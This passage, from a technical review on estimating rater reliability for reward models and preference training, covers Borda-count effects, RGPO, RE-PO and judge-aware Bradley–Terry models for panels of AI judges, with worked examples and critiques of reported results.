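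Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. They had also hoped to identify subjective items by finding those where raters disagreed with each other but agreed with themselves. But two experts who tried to label items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward often disagreed, and the labels they settled on did not predict either kind of agreement.

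### Pooled reward models and the Borda count

A reward model trained on pooled preferences has to combine conflicting ones, however much of the conflict comes from taste. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it does so by a voting rule called the Borda count. An item's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another item, averaged over the other items.

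The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair is equally common in the data, the actual number is proportional to the Borda count. The predicted number is higher for items with higher scores, so the scores must rank the items in the same order as the Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each item any score, so it is only an approximation for a real reward model, which is trained on most responses in just one comparison.

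Condorcet disliked the Borda count, and Young retells the example he used against it, with 81 voters and three candidates.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Peter | Paul | Jack |
| 1 | Peter | Jack | Paul |
| 29 | Paul | Peter | Jack |
| 10 | Paul | Jack | Peter |
| 10 | Jack | Peter | Paul |
| 1 | Jack | Paul | Peter |

Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so a majority prefers Peter to each rival. But Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12, which gives Paul 109 wins in total to Peter's 101. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes puts Paul 0.15 ahead of Peter and predicts that Paul wins 54% of their comparisons, although it would put Peter first if Jack were left out.

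If the candidates were chatbot answers, the order of the best two would depend on whether the developer had included a poor third answer. The rule also rewards dishonesty. If nine of the 30 voters in the top row falsely said they preferred Jack to Paul, Paul would drop to 100 wins and Peter would come first.

The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's score for an item with the item's percentile among that person's scores, and averages the percentiles. In their example, a college-advice chatbot learns from students, most of whom come from high-income families and find information about grants for low-income students slightly annoying. The information matters a great deal to the few who need a grant. If 80% of students lose 1 point from seeing it and 20% gain 10, including it is worth 1.2 points on average. But answers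 that include it lose 80% of comparisons with answers that don't, so the reward model learns to score them lower.

The Borda order matches the order of average scores when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every item. But the researchers proved that, in general, no method can recover the order of average scores from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. This agrees with Aiyer and Shao's result for users who each answer only once.

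A sensitivity for each rater changes who gets how many votes in this election. If every rater judges every pair equally often, the same proof shows that the sensitivity model ranks items by

Σ_k γ_k W_ki

where W_ki is the number of wins that rater k gave item i. This is a Borda count with γ_k votes for each rater. But the model estimates γ_k from how well rater k's answers fit the ranking, so people who agree with the winning side get more votes because they agree with it. That is reasonable when the ranking describes an outside fact and most raters are competent. It is hard to defend when the ranking is supposed to summarize what a population wants.

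### Choosing a target

One reply is to stop looking for a single score and model the variation. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a mean score μ and a spread τ. The probability that A beats B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(τ_A² + τ_B²))

which is Thurstone's law with a different spread for each item and no correlation. They trained it on Anthropic's dialogue data, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A version of the new method that estimates a full distribution of scores, and ranks answers by a near-worst case, reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from the pessimism, because ranking by the new model's average score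 gave 32.1%.

Without rater identities, it's impossible to tell from the spread in labels whether raters disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent. With identities, a model could estimate each group's preferences separately, but someone would still have to decide which group's answer to give. A chatbot can adapt the length of its answers to each user, but that approach can't settle a dispute about whether to help with something that might harm a third person.

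Another approach keeps reliability parameters but measures each rater only against their own repeated answers. If a rater repeats their choice on a pair with probability a, they pick the answer they prefer with probability (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. In the 60/40 example, members of both camps repeat their choice 82% of the time, so this probability is 0.9 for everyone. The minority's votes then count as much as the majority's and are not reversed.

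Self-agreement rewards careful raters, but it would also give a perfect score to someone who always picks the longer answer without reading it. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that an AI annotator repeated its own labels more reliably than human annotators did, and warned that it could be repeating a bias. Self-agreement also penalizes raters who happen to get close pairs.

The remaining option is to create a fact by writing a guideline that defines which answer is better. A project can then build gold pairs, and η_k again measures how accurately someone applies the guideline. This works best where a profession already shares a standard. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb et al., 2025) describes 203 psychiatric questions written by clinicians. Questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring have one correct answer, while those on triage (how urgently a patient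 needs care) and documentation deliberately have several plausible ones. For the triage and documentation questions, eight clinicians rated the options, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a slope and an offset for each clinician. The slope corresponds to γ_k, but the researchers assume that most differences between clinicians are legitimate, because some are stricter than others.

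A guideline moves the value judgment from the raters to whoever writes it. It also has to be very specific to remove the ambiguity. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. A guideline specific enough to settle all such questions would settle matters of taste on which users differ. If it defined shorter summaries as better, Tove would become the accurate rater, and the model would reverse Rosa's and Sam's votes.

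## Training language models with estimated rater reliability

Once a developer has decided what the labels should measure, they can use estimates of rater reliability in training in three ways. They can combine several raters' votes on each pair into one label before training, giving more weight to the votes of more reliable raters. They can keep the original labels but multiply each label's loss by a weight, or drop some labels. Or they can include η_k or γ_k in the reward model's likelihood, so that the loss accounts for rater k's errors.

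These choices lead to different rewards even when the reliability estimates are perfect. Suppose error-free raters would prefer response A to response B 90% of the time. Half the labels come from a rater with η = 1 and half from a rater with η = 0.6, who picks A only 58% of the time. With unlimited labels, a reward model would learn the following.

| Method | Fitted probability that A wins | Fitted gap |
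|---|---|---|
| Pool all labels | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Weight each label by 2η − 1 | 0.85 | 1.71 |
| Drop the second rater | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Put η in the likelihood | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Relabel every pair with the likelier answer | 1.00 | no finite value |

Weighting reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the second rater's labels count for less but are wrong just as often. Relabelling overshoots for the same reason that majority vote does. Dropping the second rater loses very little information here, since those labels carry about 1.5% as much information about the gap as the first rater's. Labels from a rater with η = 0.9 would carry 39% as much, so dropping that rater would waste a lot of information.

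A practical advantage of weighting is that it works with any measure of reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each rater's loss by a score, such as the rater's average or worst result on the consistency checks they recommend.

### How a doubtful vote moves the reward

Let d be the reward model's current gap in favour of the response that rater k chose, and let p = σ(d). Under Crowd-BT's accuracy model, the label has probability

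P = η_k p + (1 − η_k)(1 − p)

and the loss is −log P. Since p changes with d at the rate p(1 − p), widening the gap lowers the loss at the rate

(2η_k − 1) p(1 − p) / P = w − p, where w = η_k p / P

Here w is the probability, given the label, that the rater reported the true preference and did not reverse it. A gradient step then changes the network's parameters θ in proportion to

(w − p) · ∇_θ d

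The gradient ∇_θ d points in the direction that widens the gap fastest, and it is the same for every rater. The rater affects only the size and sign of the step, through w. A perfect rater has w = 1, so the coefficient on ∇_θ d is the usual 1 − p. A rater who clicks at random has w = p, so the coefficient is zero. For a rater with η_k below 0.5, w is less than p and the step narrows the gap. In the sensitivity model, the coefficient is γ_k σ(−γ_k d).

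| Rater | Push when the model is undecided | Push when it agrees by 2 | Push when it disagrees by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| η = 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| η = 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| η = 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

When the reward model scores both responses equally, a vote from the rater with η = 0.6 moves it one-fifth as far as a perfect rater's vote. When the model scores the response the rater rejected higher by 2, the vote moves it about one-eighteenth as far as a perfect rater's vote would. The same formulas apply to DPO, with its implicit reward gap in place of d.

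The raters' parameters have simple updates too. In an EM algorithm, the new η_k is the average of w over rater k's labels. For the sensitivity, Shejole and colleagues derived a formula for fixed items that would also work with the gaps from a reward model:

γ_k ← Σ d / (2 Σ κ d²), where κ = tanh(γ_k d / 2) / (2 γ_k d)

The sums run over rater k's labels, and κ uses the previous value of γ_k.

This approach doesn't require several labels per pair, because the network carries information from one pair to another. But a large network can memorize individual labels. If it memorizes a wrong one, p rises toward 1 for that label, w rises too, and the mistake raises the rater's estimated accuracy. Conflicting labels on the same pair and stopping training early both limit this.

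### Early experiments with simulated robots

The first tests used simulated raters and simple control tasks. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied raters who are reliable about only some parts of a task. They made each rater's sensitivity depend on the two clips being compared, so that it peaked at the rater's specialty and declined smoothly away from it. Four such raters provided the comparisons for PEBBLE, a system that trains a reward model and a robot controller together.

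Choosing the most sensitive rater for each pair, instead of a random one, raised the average final reward from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task. The walking result is clear, but the balancing result is less certain because there were five runs per method, with standard deviations above 330. Some pairs combined clips from two specialties, so no rater could judge them well. A rule that preferred similar clips avoided many of these pairs, but on the balancing task it helped only when combined with a preference for clips on which the reward models disagreed.

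The algorithm knew every rater's expertise in advance, so a real project could probably expect smaller gains. Daniels-Koch and Freedman reported that their first attempts to estimate expertise suggested it would be hard. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* later gave each rater a separate sensitivity for each category of question, but also assumed these values were known.

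*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimated rater reliability from the votes and used it to relabel pairs. Each vote is coded as +1 or −1, and a_i is rater i's accuracy. If raters err independently and +1 and −1 are correct equally often, the covariance between the votes of raters i and j is (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1). The table of covariances therefore determines every rater's 2a_i − 1 up to a common factor. A method called the spectral meta-learner takes these values from the table's leading eigenvector and uses them as voting weights. A rater who is right 85% of the time gets 3.5 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time, close to the 4.3 times that Young's formula would give.

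The researchers simulated 100 crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 raters), with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote beat the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by less than 4 percentage points, and its advantage grew as the raters' error rates diverged. They then trained controllers with labels from two of the 15-person crowds. In the crowd where the weighted labels were about 4 points more accurate, the controllers trained on them scored higher on all three tasks. In the other crowd, where the two kinds of label were about equally accurate, the benefit was minimal.

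Chhan and colleagues also found that the weights can identify a minority of raters with a different goal. Eleven simulated raters wanted a robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the minority's weights were mostly negative and the majority's positive. Later, the robot had learned to do both, so the two groups no longer disagreed about its behaviour and the weights no longer separated them. A rater's estimated reliability can therefore change simply because the pairs have changed. The method also requires every rater to label every pair, which is rare in language-model data.

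Hosseini and colleagues dropped that requirement by adding a signed sensitivity to PEBBLE's reward-model likelihood. Each of four simulated raters labelled a separate set of pairs, and one favoured the worse clip more often than not. When a robot arm had to sweep an object into a target, their method succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels without regard to who gave them, succeeded about half as often, and weighting the raters equally gave a success rate near zero. When the bad rater chose at random instead, all the methods learned and the differences were smaller.

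However, the likelihood alone did not make training work well. In a test with two reliable raters, two random raters and one reversed rater, the walking robot's reward levelled off at about 550 because the random raters still had too much influence while the sensitivity estimates were separating. Also multiplying each rater's loss by the size of their estimated sensitivity raised the reward to about 950. A version that used accuracy parameters instead of sensitivities reached about 850 and then became unstable. The sensitivity model had an advantage, though, because the simulated raters followed it.

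### RGPO

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues published one of the most complete tests of training language models with estimated rater reliability. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), relabels, filters and weights preference data, then trains the model with DPO or a similar loss.

RGPO estimates the raters with a Dawid–Skene model. Each pair has a hidden true label t, which can be "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". Each rater j has a three-by-three confusion matrix, whose entry C_j(t, y) is the probability that the rater answers y when the truth is t. Such a matrix can describe a rater who avoids commitment and calls many clear pairs ties, which a single accuracy parameter cannot. The method then takes these steps:

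1. For each pair, it computes the probability of each true label, which is proportional to π_t · Π_j C_j(t, y_j). Here π_t is the overall share of pairs with true label t, and the product runs over the raters who judged the pair.
2. It re-estimates the matrices and the shares from these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.
3. It gives each pair its most probable label and removes the pairs whose most probable label is a tie.
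4. It averages the diagonal of each rater's matrix to get a reliability score q_j.
5. For each remaining pair, it leaves out tie votes and computes P, the share of votes for A when rater j's vote counts q_j. The pair's consistency is s = 1 − H(P), where H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the entropy, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split.
6. It multiplies the pair's DPO loss by (tanh(s/λ) + 1)/2, with λ = 1 in the main experiments.

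The last formula makes the weights quite mild. With four equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 3-to-1 split gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.50.

This model estimates a rater's reliability, q_j, entirely from agreement with others who judged the same pairs. Unlike Crowd-BT, it doesn't use item scores or the text of the answers. q_j depends partly on how a rater uses ties, and someone who always picks the better answer but never calls a tie can score at most 0.67. The average of 0.646 on MultiPref therefore doesn't mean that raters picked the wrong answer a third of the time.

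Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two open-weight models, on the helpfulness labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The baselines used labels from an equal vote. Besides DPO, they tried SimPO, which drops the comparison with the starting model and adjusts for length, and IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. They measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table shows these percentages without and with RGPO. "LC" is AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' bias toward long answers.

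| Data | Loss | Llama, LC | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, LC | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO | 35.55 → 38.30 | 43.70 → 46.60 | 50.82 → 51.95 | 78.20 → 77.10 |
| MultiPref | SimPO | 60.45 → 63.29 | 36.10 → 37.60 | 73.09 → 80.05 | 82.80 → 85.20 |
| MultiPref | IPO | 42.04 → 42.94 | 51.90 → 53.10 | 54.56 → 55.82 | 81.30 → 80.90 |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.78 → 31.82 | 35.00 → 36.70 | 44.34 → 46.42 | 74.80 → 76.90 |
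| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 28.62 → 40.32 | 6.10 → 26.10 | 31.01 → 38.46 | 56.70 → 64.90 |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 38.72 → 38.78 | 40.00 → 41.80 | 47.56 → 48.19 | 76.40 → 78.50 |

RGPO improved 22 of these 24 results. Most of the very large gains came from SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had produced very poor results. Llama's Arena-Hard score there was 36.9% before training, 6.1% after ordinary training, and 26.1% after training with RGPO. With DPO and IPO, the average gain was 1.5 points on LC and 1.3 on Arena-Hard.

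### Where RGPO's gain comes from

Huang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered for Llama with DPO on MultiPref.

| Training method | LC | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on equal-vote labels | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| DPO after removing low-confidence votes | 36.08 | 45.20 |
| RGPO's weights only | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| RGPO's labels and filtering only | 37.48 | 45.40 |
| Full RGPO | 38.30 | 46.60 |

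The weights alone had almost no effect. The new labels and the filtering of ties account for about 70% of the gain on LC and 60% of the gain on Arena-Hard. The weights seem to add a further gain when combined with them, but two other results make that doubtful. Using the consistency s directly as the weight, which gives evenly split pairs zero weight, produced an LC of 35.54, the same as plain DPO. The best LC across the tested values of λ, 39.08, came at λ = 3, where the weights range only from 0.50 to 0.66. If giving more weight to pairs with reliable agreement were an important part of the method, stronger weights should not have removed the gain.

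The remaining explanations for the improvement are the labels and the filtering, which the experiment didn't separate. Weighting votes equally produced ties in 12.27% of MultiPref pairs, compared with 29.03% under RGPO. With ties removed, RGPO trained on 7,424 pairs and the baseline on 9,177. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO shortened training by 19% per epoch and credit its focus on high-quality labels, but it also had 19% fewer pairs to process. Part of the improvement may likewise come from leaving out contested pairs, which a developer could do by vote margin without estimating rater reliability.

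The comparison with confidence filtering doesn't rule this out. That filter removed only the 1,712 of 41,844 votes (4%) that raters had marked as unsure or guesses, yet it produced about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard. A fairer control would remove the same number of pairs as RGPO, choosing those with the closest votes. The outcome isn't obvious, because *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that restricting training to high-agreement pairs made summaries worse.

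The HelpSteer2 results are another reason to doubt that knowing which rater gave each label matters much. The dataset has no rater identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as one rater. They argue that the positions differ systematically, since the first three have higher average scores and the last has the smallest differences between answers. But these patterns could come from how the project collected the labels, for instance if it requested extra labels only for difficult pairs. With DPO, these stand-ins for raters gave LC gains of 3.0 and 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 and 1.1 points for the real identities in MultiPref.

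The sizes of the gains are also uncertain. Huang and colleagues list a single random seed, and a significance test on the benchmark's prompts doesn't measure how much results would vary if they trained the model again. LC ranged from 36.07 to 39.08 depending on λ, a spread slightly larger than the main gain. All six values of λ beat plain DPO on both benchmarks, by an average of 1.8 points on LC and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. These averages are probably a better estimate of the gain than the main result.

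Some of the reliability estimates were unstable. Most raters who scored below 0.4 on MultiPref had labelled very few pairs. A prior like BBQ's would limit this problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead computes sensitivity from information about the rater, using the same parameters for everyone. Evidence from similar people then helps estimate the sensitivity of raters with few labels, but this also means judging individuals by their group.

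### Accuracy parameters inside DPO

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison to RGPO because it uses the same dataset but puts η_k inside the likelihood. It starts every rater at η = 0.9. For each batch of labels, it computes w, takes a training step with the loss −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p), and moves each η_k a tenth of the way toward that rater's average w in the batch. With w held fixed, the gradient of this loss is the w − p derived above, so each step fits Crowd-BT with a language model in place of the item scores.

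On MultiPref, with a separate η_k for each of the 227 raters, LC rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. With a different AI judge, the gains were 4.1 and 2.7 points, so they don't depend on a single judge. Most raters' estimated accuracies were close to 1, but some were much lower.

Cao and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the raters' true accuracies if the language model's preference probabilities are already correct. This assumption is strong because a model with correct probabilities would have nothing left to learn from the raters. They also tested the estimates by flipping known shares of labels in copies of a dataset. The estimates tracked the true accuracies closely, but the flips were random, whereas real raters tend to make the same mistakes.

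Like RGPO, the method produced gains even without information about individual raters. Cao and colleagues also trained on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, treating all the labels as coming from one rater because the pairs don't record who labelled them. The method then reduces to the likelihood loss for a single flip rate, except that it learns the rate during training. LC still rose from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama. The Mistral gain, the largest in the study, depended heavily on the settings. Seven other combinations of starting accuracy and update speed gave gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points, averaging 2.8.

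Label smoothing, which is the conservative loss with a fixed flip rate, sometimes matched or beat RE-PO. With SimPO on Llama, it reached an LC of 48.1%, compared with 46.9% for RE-PO. It also beat RE-PO on Mistral with CPO, another relative of DPO.

The table compares the gains in LC from DPO with each method.

| Method | Data | Model | Real rater identities | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
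| RGPO | MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | Yes | 2.8 |
| RGPO | MultiPref | Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 1.1 |
| RE-PO | MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | Yes | 4.4 |
| RE-PO | MultiPref | Mistral-7B | Yes | 3.0 |
| RGPO | HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B | No | 3.0 |
| RGPO | HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B | No | 2.1 |
| RE-PO | UltraFeedback prompts | Llama-3-8B | No | 3.3 |
| RE-PO | UltraFeedback prompts | Mistral-7B | No | 7.0 |

The average gain was 2.8 points with real rater identities and 3.9 without them. A gain over plain DPO is therefore weak evidence that telling raters apart helped, though the datasets differ, so this comparison doesn't show that identities are useless. A researcher could test their effect directly by running the same method on MultiPref with the identities shuffled or with one accuracy shared by all raters. Neither study reports doing so.

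### Correcting labels without knowing the raters

An experiment in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) suggests that such gains could also come from weighting each comparison separately, without any rater information. The method replaces η_k in the likelihood with a weight for each comparison. A penalty keeps this weight at 1 unless the label strongly contradicts the model, in which case the weight falls and can reach 0, which reverses the label.

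A single label gives little evidence of whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues proved that, even when the true gap d is known and a label has a 50% chance of being flipped, the best possible test for a flip errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. This limit is the theoretical reason for linking labels from the same rater.

The researchers took 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, flipped some of the labels at random, and trained a small Qwen model on them. The table shows how often a reward model acting as judge preferred this model's responses to those of a model trained with plain DPO on the unflipped labels. Each figure is an average over three runs.

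| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust loss, true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Conservative loss, true flip rate | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO, an earlier method that also corrects individual labels, did as well as the new one, although it spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels. The new method targeted wrong labels more accurately but still caught only about 30% of the flipped ones. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels had been flipped, with win rates of 53.8% and 52.8%, so their advantage can't come only from finding wrong labels. They probably also help by preventing the language model from fitting individual labels too closely. The conservative loss also softens the labels but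 failed, which shows that not every way of softening them achieves this.

The same effect could explain some of the gains from RGPO and RE-PO. It would also fit Stiennon and colleagues' finding that leaving out raters with lower agreement did not help.

All of these language-model experiments used AI systems to score the results. A method that gives less weight to some of the MultiPref raters could produce a model that an AI judge scores highly but that serves those raters worse, and neither RGPO's nor RE-PO's evaluation would detect this. One test would be to have the same raters, including those with low estimated reliability, judge the trained models' answers.

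## Language models as judges of unequal reliability

The AI judges that scored those trained models are raters too, and some are much better than others. Many projects now ask a panel of language models to compare the same answers, then average the results as if the judges were equally good. To improve on this, researchers have returned to the rater models from crowdsourcing, which suit AI judges better than human crowds in several ways.

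One advantage of language models as judges is that they can each give many more answers than a person. The people who compared texts for reading difficulty gave about 20 answers each, while Xu and colleagues collected about 36,000 comparisons from 18 judges, or about 2,000 per judge. A hundred times as many answers would cut the standard error of an accuracy parameter from the earlier figure of 0.17 to about 0.017.

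A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so anyone with access to these probabilities can also measure how strongly an AI judge prefers "A" over "B". AI judges rarely reverse their answers on purpose, so most of the new reliability models give each judge a sensitivity γ_k instead of an accuracy parameter.

### BT-σ: using the judges' probabilities

Qian, Sun and colleagues designed the BT-σ model in *Who can we trust?* for judges that report probabilities. They average each judge's probabilities over both orders of a pair. If a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 30% chance when it comes second, they record 60%.

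BT-σ divides each score gap by a judge parameter σ_k (unrelated to the function σ), which is the same as multiplying it by a sensitivity γ_k = 1/σ_k. If p_kij is the probability that judge k gives to i over j, the model maximizes

Σ_k Σ_(i,j) [p_kij log σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j)) + (1 − p_kij) log σ(γ_k(s_j − s_i))]

With every γ_k set to 1, BT-σ becomes the pooled "soft" Bradley–Terry model, which gives the same scores as averaging the judges' probabilities on each pair before fitting. A judge that answers at random then pulls every average towards 50%. When the γ_k can vary, BT-σ can lower that judge's γ_k instead.

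The researchers tested the method with eight small open-weight models as judges. The SummEval dataset has 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, which people scored for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Topical-Chat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. The table shows the average rank correlation with the human scores, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Input from judges | Judge parameter | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
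|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | Probabilities | None | 45.15 | 54.64 |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | Verdicts | None | 47.34 | 57.26 |
| Crowd-BT | Verdicts | η_k | 48.35 | not tested |
| Hard BT-σ | Verdicts | γ_k | 48.31 | 60.15 |
| Pooled soft Bradley–Terry | Probabilities | None | 49.40 | 58.50 |
| BT-σ | Probabilities | γ_k | 50.50 | 59.92 |

BT-σ beat Crowd-BT by 2.2 points on SummEval, but it used probabilities, while Crowd-BT used only verdicts. When BT-σ was also limited to verdicts, it scored almost the same as Crowd-BT. The lead therefore seems to come from the probabilities, not from replacing η_k with γ_k. This fits the earlier finding that the choice between the two families matters little.

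Adding judge parameters to the soft model raised the SummEval score by 1.1 points. Most of that came from coherence, which rose 3.4 points. Qian and colleagues tested statistical significance only against the average win probability, so the gain over the pooled soft model could be partly due to chance.

The panel also did little or no better than its best member. Gemma-2-9B alone scored 50.40 on SummEval with soft Bradley–Terry. On Topical-Chat, it scored 63.66 with verdicts, higher than any result for the full panel. The case for BT-σ is that a team without human labels doesn't know which judge is best.

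### What a judge's sensitivity measures

BT-σ doesn't use human scores, so it has to estimate the judges' sensitivities from patterns in their answers. One such pattern is how often a judge contradicts itself by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. On SummEval, the estimated sensitivities had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the judges avoided these cycles and 0.72 with how well they agreed with people. On Topical-Chat, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.67.

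With only eight judges, these correlations are imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.03 to 0.94. But the order was the same on both datasets, and it makes sense because a judge with cyclic preferences can't fit any single ranking well.

The cycle measure probably includes position bias as well. Qian and colleagues report an average cycle rate of 44% for judgments of how engaging the Topical-Chat replies were. With six replies and one verdict per pair, at most 40% of triples can form cycles, so they probably counted cycles before averaging the verdicts from the two presentation orders.

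Using probabilities can also make a confident judge appear more reliable than a more accurate one. Suppose one judge orders 80% of pairs correctly and always gives its choice a probability of 95%, while another orders 95% correctly but always gives its choice a probability of 70%. Their average probabilities for the better item are 77% and 68%. If all the pairs have the same known gap, BT-σ therefore gives the less accurate judge 1.6 times the sensitivity of the other. Hard BT-σ would rank these two judges correctly because it doesn't use their stated confidence.

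Requiring probabilities also limits which judges a project can use, since many commercial models don't provide them. Hard BT-σ and the model of Xu and colleagues need only verdicts.

### Confidence intervals and the cost of pooling

Xu and colleagues use the same formula with verdicts, counting a tie as half a win for each side. They mainly add a way to measure uncertainty. They proved that, with enough independent answers, the estimates follow a normal distribution around the true values. An analyst can therefore calculate a standard error for each score or score difference, then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from the estimate to get a 95% confidence interval.

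A pooled model's intervals also shrink, but around the wrong value. Suppose A is 1 above B and two judges with sensitivities of 4 and 0.25 each make half of the comparisons. The more sensitive judge picks A 98% of the time and the less sensitive one 56%, so the pooled share is 77% and the pooled model converges to a gap of 1.22.

| Comparisons | Typical pooled 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 1 |
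|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 to 1.69 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 1.07 to 1.37 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 1.17 to 1.27 | about 0% |

Simulations by Xu and colleagues showed the same pattern. With 10 to 100 items and 5 to 20 judges, the judge-aware intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time at every sample size, while the pooled intervals did so less often as the data grew.

However, the pooled model in this example still puts A first and gets only the size of the gap wrong. The same should hold in the simulations, where every judge was equally likely to receive any pair, because careless raters who are spread evenly don't change the order. More data makes a pooled *ranking* confidently wrong only if some judges see particular items more often than other judges do, or if the judges disagree about the order.

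The widths of the intervals are also hard to compare. In the data with 18 judges, the average width was 0.185 for the judge-aware model and 0.211 for the pooled one, which Xu and colleagues present as a gain in precision. But the judge-aware scores cover a smaller range. As a share of the distance between the best and worst models' scores, the average interval was 10.1% for the judge-aware model and 9.5% for the pooled one. A fair comparison of precision would need intervals for the differences between the scored models, relative to the size of those differences.

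### How much the judge-aware ranking improves

Xu and colleagues tested a panel of six weaker judges and two stronger ones. Allowing for each judge's sensitivity raised the Spearman rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The two judges picked as strong got the highest sensitivities, 3.5 and 2.9, although one of the supposedly weaker judges got 2.8. The lowest sensitivity was 0.05.

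But the reference was the judge-aware model's own fit to the complete data, so the test favours that model. The result shows that the weighted fit to eight judges resembles the weighted fit to the whole panel, which would be true even if both were wrong in the same way.

A comparison with human votes is better evidence. For 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), the rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.9955 for the judge-aware model and 0.9699 for the pooled one. Three swaps of neighbouring chatbots would produce a correlation of 0.9955, so there was little room for improvement. Xu and colleagues also point out that their model moves GPT-4 from third place to first, in line with the consensus at the time. However, GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 is only 0.003, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.21.

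Estimating sensitivities also requires data. Xu and colleagues found that when there are few comparisons, spreading them over more judges could make the ranking worse, because each judge's sensitivity is then estimated from fewer answers. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, analysed this trade-off for judges that give ratings instead of comparisons. Compared with knowing every judge's true reliability, taking a plain average of the ratings loses a fixed amount of accuracy, Δ, while estimating the reliabilities from N items loses about κ/N, where κ depends on the model. Weighting by estimated reliability is therefore more accurate than the plain average when N is above κ/Δ, which is small when judges differ a lot.

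Ahn estimates a separate reliability for each aspect being rated, because the best judge of coherence can be among the worst judges of relevance. On SummEval, though, giving BT-σ a separate sensitivity for each aspect raised its score only from 50.50 to 50.64.

### HJA: when judges disagree about the order

A sensitivity alone can't describe a judge who disagrees with the consensus about only some pairs, like the coding expert in the earlier example from Yu and colleagues. Their heterogeneous judge-aware model, HJA, can. In its simplest form, the log-odds that judge k picks i over j are

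γ_k(μ_i − μ_j) + u_k(v_i − v_j)

Here μ_i is item i's consensus score and γ_k is judge k's sensitivity to the consensus. In the second term, which describes systematic disagreement, v_i is how much of a disputed feature item i has and u_k is the weight judge k gives that feature. The model can include several such features.

To separate the two terms, Yu and colleagues require the sensitivities to average 1, the u_k to sum to zero over the judges, and the disputed feature to be uncorrelated with the consensus scores. The consensus is then the average of the judges' scores.

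In the coding example, where A is the correct answer and B has a fatal bug, all three judges have γ_k = 1 and the following scores.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus score | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Expert's adjustment | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expert's total score | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
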